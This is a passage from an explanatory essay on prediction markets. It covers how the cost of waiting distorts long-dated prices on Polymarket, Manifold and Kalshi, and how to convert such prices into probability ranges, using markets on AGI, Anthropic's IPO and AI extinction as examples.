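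Gebele and Matthes found the same order in actual Polymarket prices. The highest NO and YES prices were closer to $1 in markets with conversion than in those without, and closer in events with six to eight outcomes than in those with three to five. These differences were clearest at medium and long horizons, where waiting should cost the most. This is better evidence than the comparison with Kalshi, because all the markets are on one exchange and the theory predicts the ranking by number of outcomes. It doesn't prove that conversion causes the whole difference, because a race with eight candidates may also attract different traders.

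Conversion fees and trading fees reduce the benefit. Conversion also doesn't help with a lone yes-or-no question, such as whether a war will start by June, because there is no second NO share to combine with the first. Many of the dramatic events that "Nothing Ever Happens" bettors look for are questions of this kind. Gebele and Matthes therefore argue that Polymarket would do better to spend its holding rewards on markets without conversion, where the full dollar stays locked. The March 2026 list of markets with holding rewards included the 2028 presidential nominations, which have many rival candidates.

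### Manifold's changing loans

Nobody can put mana in a bank or exchange it for dollars, so the main drawback of a locked bet on Manifold is that its owner can't use that mana for other bets. For years the site offered free daily loans to address this. Each day users could borrow a small percentage of the mana still tied up in their bets and repay it when the bets settled. A commenter on *Manifold should lean into the loans system and improve it* (2026) recalled that the daily percentage was once 4% and had since fallen to 1.5% and then 1%. At 1% a day, a user will have borrowed back 63% of the stake after 100 days.

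The loans also let people bet more than they owned, and some ended up owing mana. Manifold stopped the loans in 2024 as part of a wider overhaul. A Manifold user who defended the overhaul on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed that nothing was left to offset the cost of waiting, but thought the loans had only masked the problem by letting people borrow too much. The loans later came back, and by mid-2025 at least one active trader was using them every day.

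Manifold changed the system several times in January 2026. The first change, described in its *New financial system* (2026), replaced the daily loan with margin loans, which users could take at any time at 0.03% interest a day, or 11.6% a year with compounding. Users could borrow no more than 5% of their net worth against any one market.

Borrowing on demand removed an advantage the old loans had given to long bets. Those loans built up slowly, and users had to repay them when a market settled, so users could borrow more by holding positions for a long time. Manifold therefore paired the margin loans with 5% yearly interest on open positions. It soon brought back the free daily loans as well, and then withdrew the interest.

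The main problem with the interest was that anyone can create a market on Manifold. One user announced in advance that they would open a market called "resolves YES" and put nearly their whole balance in it. Manifold limited the interest to listed, ranked and actively traded markets, but users still created more fake markets to collect it than the site had expected. Manifold also said that its free loans made interest less necessary, and that other promotions would excite users more for the same amount of mana. Paying the interest in extra shares confused people, but was safer than paying it daily in mana, which would have invited further abuse.

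According to Manifold, by April 2026 it offered free loans of 1% to 3% a day, depending on the user's membership. Margin loans still cost 0.03% a day but were only for paying members. The 5% limit per market remained, and users could borrow against a market only if it had more than ten traders and was at least a day old. The site listed no interest on positions.

### Loans or interest?

In *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, Brad (2026) used an example bet to argue for interest. Someone stakes 100 mana on a fair coin flip that settles in seven days. They get back 100 mana on average, but they value a payment 1% less for each day they have to wait (a daily discount factor of 0.99).

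Without loans, the expected payout is worth 100 × 0.99^7 = 93.2 mana today, a loss of 6.8. With the daily loan, the bettor borrows about 1 mana each day and repays all 6.8 on the seventh. Having that mana for a few days is worth only 0.2, so the loss is still 6.6. If Manifold instead paid 1 mana a day in interest, which the bettor keeps, the loss would be 0.07.

Brad's general point is right. A loan changes only the timing of the bettor's mana, so unless it covers the whole stake immediately, an impatient bettor still loses something. But interest of 1% a day is far more than Manifold ever offered. At 5% a year, the seven payments would be worth less than 0.1 mana in total, and the loss would be 6.7 mana, slightly larger than with the loan.

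Seven days is also too short to show how much difference the loans can make, so the next table adds a one-year bet by someone who discounts at 5% a year. The figures assume no caps on borrowing.

| | Seven days, losing 1% a day | One year, losing 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.8 mana lost | 4.8 mana lost |
| Free loan of 1% a day | 6.6 mana lost | 1.3 mana lost |
| Interest at 5% a year | 6.7 mana lost | about zero |

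For the patient bettor, the free loan covers almost three-quarters of the cost of a one-year wait, and interest covers all of it. Both cover little of the cost for someone who loses 1% a day by waiting.

Skilled bettors may matter most for accuracy. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) argues that they give up betting profits as well as interest when their mana is stuck, and that 5% a year doesn't make up for those profits. Loans let them use some of that mana again. One active trader with about 120,000 mana said that when the free loans disappeared for a while in January, they stopped accepting bets with an expected gain of 1.8% and required at least 4%. This is one person's account, but it matches what the no-trade range predicts.

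Ziddletwix, a user with about 2 million mana, thought that interest solved the wrong problem. Interest might make a market that settles next year as attractive as one that settles next week, but Manifold wants people to bet on both, and many stop using the site when they run out of mana. A small daily loan brings them back. Loans also cost the site little, apart from the occasional user who can't repay them, whereas 5% interest would have given Ziddletwix alone 100,000 mana a year.

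The limit on total borrowing weakens the case for loans. Once users have reached it, each new long-dated bet uses up cash they can't replace, and short-dated bets look better again. Several of the site's heaviest borrowers complained about this in January.

Kalshi wants to offer margin trading with real money, which would let traders put up less than the full dollar behind each pair of shares. In March 2026 an affiliate obtained a licence to handle margin accounts, as Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Secures License to Offer Margin Trading to Pros* (2026) reported, but the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, still had to approve changes to the exchange's rules. In May a U.S. Senate letter (2026) urged the regulator to refuse. If a buyer could put up 48 cents for a 96-cent NO share and borrow the rest, the 4-cent gain would be 8.3% of the buyer's own money before interest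 on the loan. If the event happened, the buyer would lose the 48 cents and still owe the 48 cents borrowed.

### Paying for liquidity

Exchanges also subsidize trading itself, which is different from paying people to wait. On Manifold, a pool of mana funds each market's automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. The fee for creating a market goes into the pool, and anyone can add more. The larger the pool, the less a trade of a given size moves the price.

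Manifold tells people who add mana to a market's liquidity pool to expect to lose some of it. They can't withdraw it, and they get back only what is left when the market resolves, which shrinks as the price moves away from where it was when they added the mana. If a market opens at 50% and the event turns out to be very unlikely, the first traders to realize this can buy NO cheaply from the pool, so the subsidy in effect rewards them for correcting the price. If the market then resolves NO, the pool is left with YES shares that pay nothing.

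That prize goes to whoever corrects the price, and it doesn't grow with the length of the wait. Suppose a trader wants to buy a large number of NO shares listed at 96 cents. With a small pool, the purchase might push their average price up to 97.5 cents, for a return of 2.6% if NO wins. With a very large pool, they would pay barely more than 96 cents and earn almost 4.2%. No pool can raise the return above 4.2%, so a trader who could make 5% on other bets in the same time still won't buy.

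Polymarket's rewards for posting offers have the same limitation. They go only to offers near the midpoint, which narrows the spread and lets a NO buyer enter or leave more cheaply, but a NO owner who simply holds the shares until settlement receives no reward.

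## Turning a long-dated price into a probability, with AI questions as the test

To turn a long-dated price into a probability, we first need to know how much of the price compensates traders for waiting. Several studies of real trades give partial answers, but their findings differ on how much of the overpricing comes from market mechanics.

### What nearly certain shares cost

Gebele and Matthes estimated the charge for waiting from Polymarket shares that were almost sure to win. They used markets where YES or NO had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week, excluding those with conversion and those whose price later reversed sharply. For each length of wait, they took the highest prices, where doubt about the outcome should be smallest, and treated the gap below $1 as payment for waiting. The implied return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how close to the highest price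 a share had to be for them to include it.

They then checked whether this charge explains why long-dated favourites look too cheap. Among shares at 90 cents or more, the average gap between payout and price grew by about 6 cents for each extra year of waiting. Dividing each price by the estimated discount factor removed 48% to 88% of that pattern.

Leaving out the reversals probably inflates these figures. Suppose NO shares in 100 markets trade at 95 cents with a year to go, and five lose, so 95 cents was the right price. If the researchers drop the five losers as reversals, the other 95 all pay $1, and the 5-cent gain on each looks like a 5.3% return for waiting. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt about outcomes biases their rates upwards.

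The adjustment also did little for overall accuracy, because most of the error in distant markets comes from uncertainty about the future. In markets more than 180 days from settlement, it improved the Brier score (the average squared difference between price and outcome) by only 0.6%. A narrower measure of calibration, which compares prices with how often events happen, improved by 20%.

The waiting charge had a correlation of only about 0.37 with lending rates on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, and a weak one with Treasury yields. It should rise and fall with such rates if it reflects what traders could earn on their money elsewhere.

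In 2013, Page and Clemen found a similar pattern on Intrade, an older exchange that is now defunct. Longshots cost too much and favourites too little when settlement was far off, but the bias was no longer significant when contracts were near closing. Intrade's data make it hard to separate the cost of waiting from the exchange's charges and the greater uncertainty of distant events.

### What buyers of cheap shares earned

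Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have returned if the buyer had held it until settlement, before fees. The answer for longshots depends on how they average:

| Weighting | Below 10 cents | 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Every market counts equally | −6.3% | +0.28% |
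| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.39% |

An event is a group of related markets, such as those on all the candidates in one election. Longshots did worst in the largest events, losing 34% in those with more than 25 markets, and these events have a large effect on the average when every market counts equally. The dollar-weighted loss is larger because buyers spent more in events with poor returns, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The market-weighted result is also sensitive to which markets are included, changing from a 6.3% loss to a 31% gain when only markets scheduled to close at least 90 days before the data end are kept.

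Some results count against a mechanical explanation. With markets weighted equally, longshots lost 5.2% even where Polymarket reported no fees. They lost 7.8% where traders could share collateral across rival outcomes through conversion, and 5.9% where they couldn't. If locked money were the main cause, conversion should have reduced the losses. But the difference is well within the margin of error, and events with shared collateral have about three times as many markets each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversion.

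The two Polymarket studies also measure different things. Gebele and Matthes measure how many cents a nearly certain share falls short of $1 as the wait gets longer. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measure percentage returns on cheap shares and don't adjust for the length of the wait. Their average longshot cost 1.17 cents, so a 19% loss is only 0.23 cents a share. Waiting one month at 4% a year costs 0.33 cents on a dollar. A NO buyer would hardly notice that amount, but it could account for the whole loss on the YES side.

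But waiting can't explain the losses on very short bets. In markets scheduled to close within a day of the purchase, longshots still lost 10.9 cents per dollar. A day's interest on a dollar at 4% is about 0.01 cents, or 1% of the price of a 1.17-cent share.

Kalshi's short-dated markets show a larger bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) collected 156,986 YES prices from 2021 to April 2025, along with the matching NO prices, from the last ten days before each market closed. Buyers of shares priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. Ten days of interest at 4% a year is only 0.11 cents per dollar. The taker's fee on a 5-cent share was about 0.33 cents, or 7% of the price.

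Kalshi's interest payments make little difference to this result. Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024. About a third of the prices date from 2024 and another third from 2025, so between about one third and two thirds of the sample comes from the period with interest. The bias was less than half as steep in 2025 as in 2024, but it was almost as low in 2022, when Kalshi paid no interest.

Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the losses only with a model in which traders overestimate small chances. In their preferred version, traders on average give an event with a 5% chance a probability of about 9%. So correcting a price for the wait may still leave it too high.

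### From a price to a range of probabilities

Running the no-trade range backwards gives the beliefs that a known price leaves open:

1. Read the resolution rule and write down exactly what would make YES pay.
2. Find the prices at which someone could buy now, *a* for YES and *n* for NO, and add any fee to each.
3. Note the years until settlement, T, and any yearly interest on the position, i.
4. Choose a yearly return, r, that traders could earn elsewhere, and calculate D = ((1 + i)/(1 + r))^T. It is worth trying both a low and a high rate.
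5. The range runs from 1 − n/D to a/D. If the lower end is negative, use zero, and if the upper end is above 100%, use 100%.

Suppose YES costs 9 cents and NO costs 91 cents, with two years left and no interest paid by the exchange. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, D, the present value of a dollar paid at the end, is 0.925. Buying NO then makes sense only for someone who puts the chance below 1 − 0.91/0.925, or 1.6%, and buying YES only for someone who puts it above 0.09/0.925, or 9.7%. Anyone whose estimate falls in between has no reason to trade. At 10% a year, D is 0.826 and the range runs from zero to 10.9%, so the price is consistent with traders believing the event is impossible. Even if the exchange paid 4% interest, a trader who could earn 10% elsewhere would have no reason to sell YES at 9 cents.

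The true probability can lie outside the range if traders are badly wrong, so the range is not a confidence interval. When a few enthusiasts hold up the price of a far-fetched event, most traders' beliefs are likely to be near the bottom of the range.

### AI contracts in 2026

A series of deadlines for the same event is useful because the waiting charge should grow predictably with each deadline. In April 2026, Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that also offers prediction markets, listed three deadlines for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* AGI usually means AI about as capable as a person. The next table uses the displayed percentages as prices and assumes no interest and a mid-April date.

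| Deadline | Price | Range at 4% | Range at 10% | Highest price if nobody expected the event, at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15 cents | 12.6–15.4% | 9.1–16.0% | 2.7 cents |
| Before 2028 | 26 cents | 20.9–27.8% | 13.0–30.6% | 6.4 cents |
| Before 2030 | 44 cents | 35.3–50.9% | 20.3–62.6% | 13.5 cents |

The last column shows the highest prices that waiting costs alone could support if traders thought the event was impossible. The actual prices were several times higher, so most of each price must have come from people who expected the event or wanted to bet on it anyway. But the longest contract is hard to interpret because of the wait. At 10%, its 44-cent price is consistent with a probability anywhere from 20% to more than 60%.

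The resolution rule matters at least as much as the discount. YES pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and the company has its own reasons to make or avoid that announcement, so the price isn't a forecast of when AI will match people.

In late 2025, The Information reported prices of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and Polymarket for such an announcement during 2026. By April, the price was at the top of that range, even though less time remained before the same deadline and the waiting charge was smaller. If the contracts were comparable, traders had become more confident that the announcement would happen.

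A later example has actual offers to trade. On 4 November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had attracted $319,365 in bets on what the AI developer would be worth when it first sold shares to the public. The market's end date was 31 December 2027, almost 14 months away. These are three of the outcomes, before fees and assuming no interest:

| Valuation | Volume | Buy YES | Buy NO | Range at 4% | Range at 10% |
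|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | $67,976 | 68.3 cents | 37.3 cents | 61.0–71.5% | 58.4–76.3% |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | $127,216 | 21.0 cents | 85.0 cents | 11.1–22.0% | 5.1–23.4% |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | $52,326 | 11.1 cents | 96.8 cents | 0–11.6% | 0–12.4% |

For the highest of these valuations, Polymarket displayed 7%, the midpoint between a bid of 3.2 cents and an ask of 11.1 cents. That spread of almost 8 cents is larger than the 4.4 cents that waiting until the end date would cost at 4% interest, so thin trading obscures the probability more than the wait does. An early share sale would presumably settle the question sooner and reduce the cost of waiting, but it would not narrow the spread.

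The distortion reverses above 50 cents. If the midpoint price is y, the middle of the probability range is 50% + (y − 50%)/D, which is always further from 50% than the price is. At a 10% return elsewhere, the 7.2-cent midpoint becomes about 2%, while the 65.5-cent midpoint for the most likely valuation becomes about 67%. Waiting tends to make YES too cheap when it costs more than 50 cents, so "Nothing Ever Happens" betting has a mechanical advantage only when the event already looks unlikely. Someone who buys NO at 37.3 cents doesn't get that advantage.

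### Bets on human extinction

The procedure fails for questions about whether AI will wipe out humanity, because nobody would be alive to collect on YES. NO and a Treasury bill both pay only if people survive, so a trader choosing between them can ignore the chance of extinction and buy NO whenever YES costs more than 1 − D. The price therefore can't be used to estimate that chance.

*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a 2024 post by a developer at a play-money exchange, described a Manifold market that had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30%. The post attributed this price to the long lock-up and the larger stakes that NO buyers need. If the price was 30% in September 2023, a NO share cost 70 mana and would pay 100 a little over six years later, a return of 5.8% a year. Manifold's free loans partly offset the lock-up, but a skilled user could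 probably earn more on short bets, so even someone certain of survival had little reason to push the price down.

On the forum LessWrong, the user scrooge mcduck wrote that such markets work more like opinion polls. A comment on *AI doom markets* called them "mana-weighted polls", since users with more mana have more influence on the price. Some users have tried questions that can settle while people are still alive. One asks whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Traders on either side of that market can collect if they are right, but it measures what Yudkowsky will say.

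### If AI raises interest rates

For AI questions, the return available elsewhere may depend on what traders expect from AI. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued since 2023 that expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, or to die. In a standard model, the real rate is roughly ρ + δ + γg, where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds eight percentage points to the rate.

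They use this argument to infer investors' expectations about AI from bond prices. Unlike a bet on extinction, a bet on rising interest rates can pay out before the event, as soon as other investors start to expect transformative AI.

A higher rate widens the range for every long-dated question, as the 10% columns above show. With AI questions, YES may also pay just when money is worth less to the winner. Suppose a trader holds only stocks and values an extra dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth. If an AI boom would make those stocks return 30% a year for two years, a dollar paid in the boom is worth 1/1.3², or 59 cents, to the trader today. They would buy YES on the boom at 9 cents only if they put its chance above 15%, compared with 9.7% in the earlier example. For such questions, the true probability could be well above the price.

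### Returns on earlier technology bets

The closest direct evidence on AI bets comes from the 3,656 resolved markets in the Tech category of Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data. With markets weighted equally, longshots lost 20.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.6% to 35.7%. Weighted by dollars, they lost 18.9%, but that interval includes zero. Shares at 90 cents or more gained about 0.8% under both weightings.

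A 20.7% loss would turn a 9-cent price into a probability of about 7%. This estimate already includes any charge for waiting, so subtracting that charge again would be a mistake. The estimate may be a poor guide to long-dated AI questions, because the category includes technology other than AI and almost 10% of the money spent in it went into markets that hadn't resolved by the end of March 2026.

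AI's recent record is another reason not to rely too much on past returns. In September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a team at OpenAI had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard mathematical model of moving fluids, break down in some cases. Anyone who had bought NO on such a breakthrough at 96 cents would have needed 24 winning bets at the same price to recover the loss.
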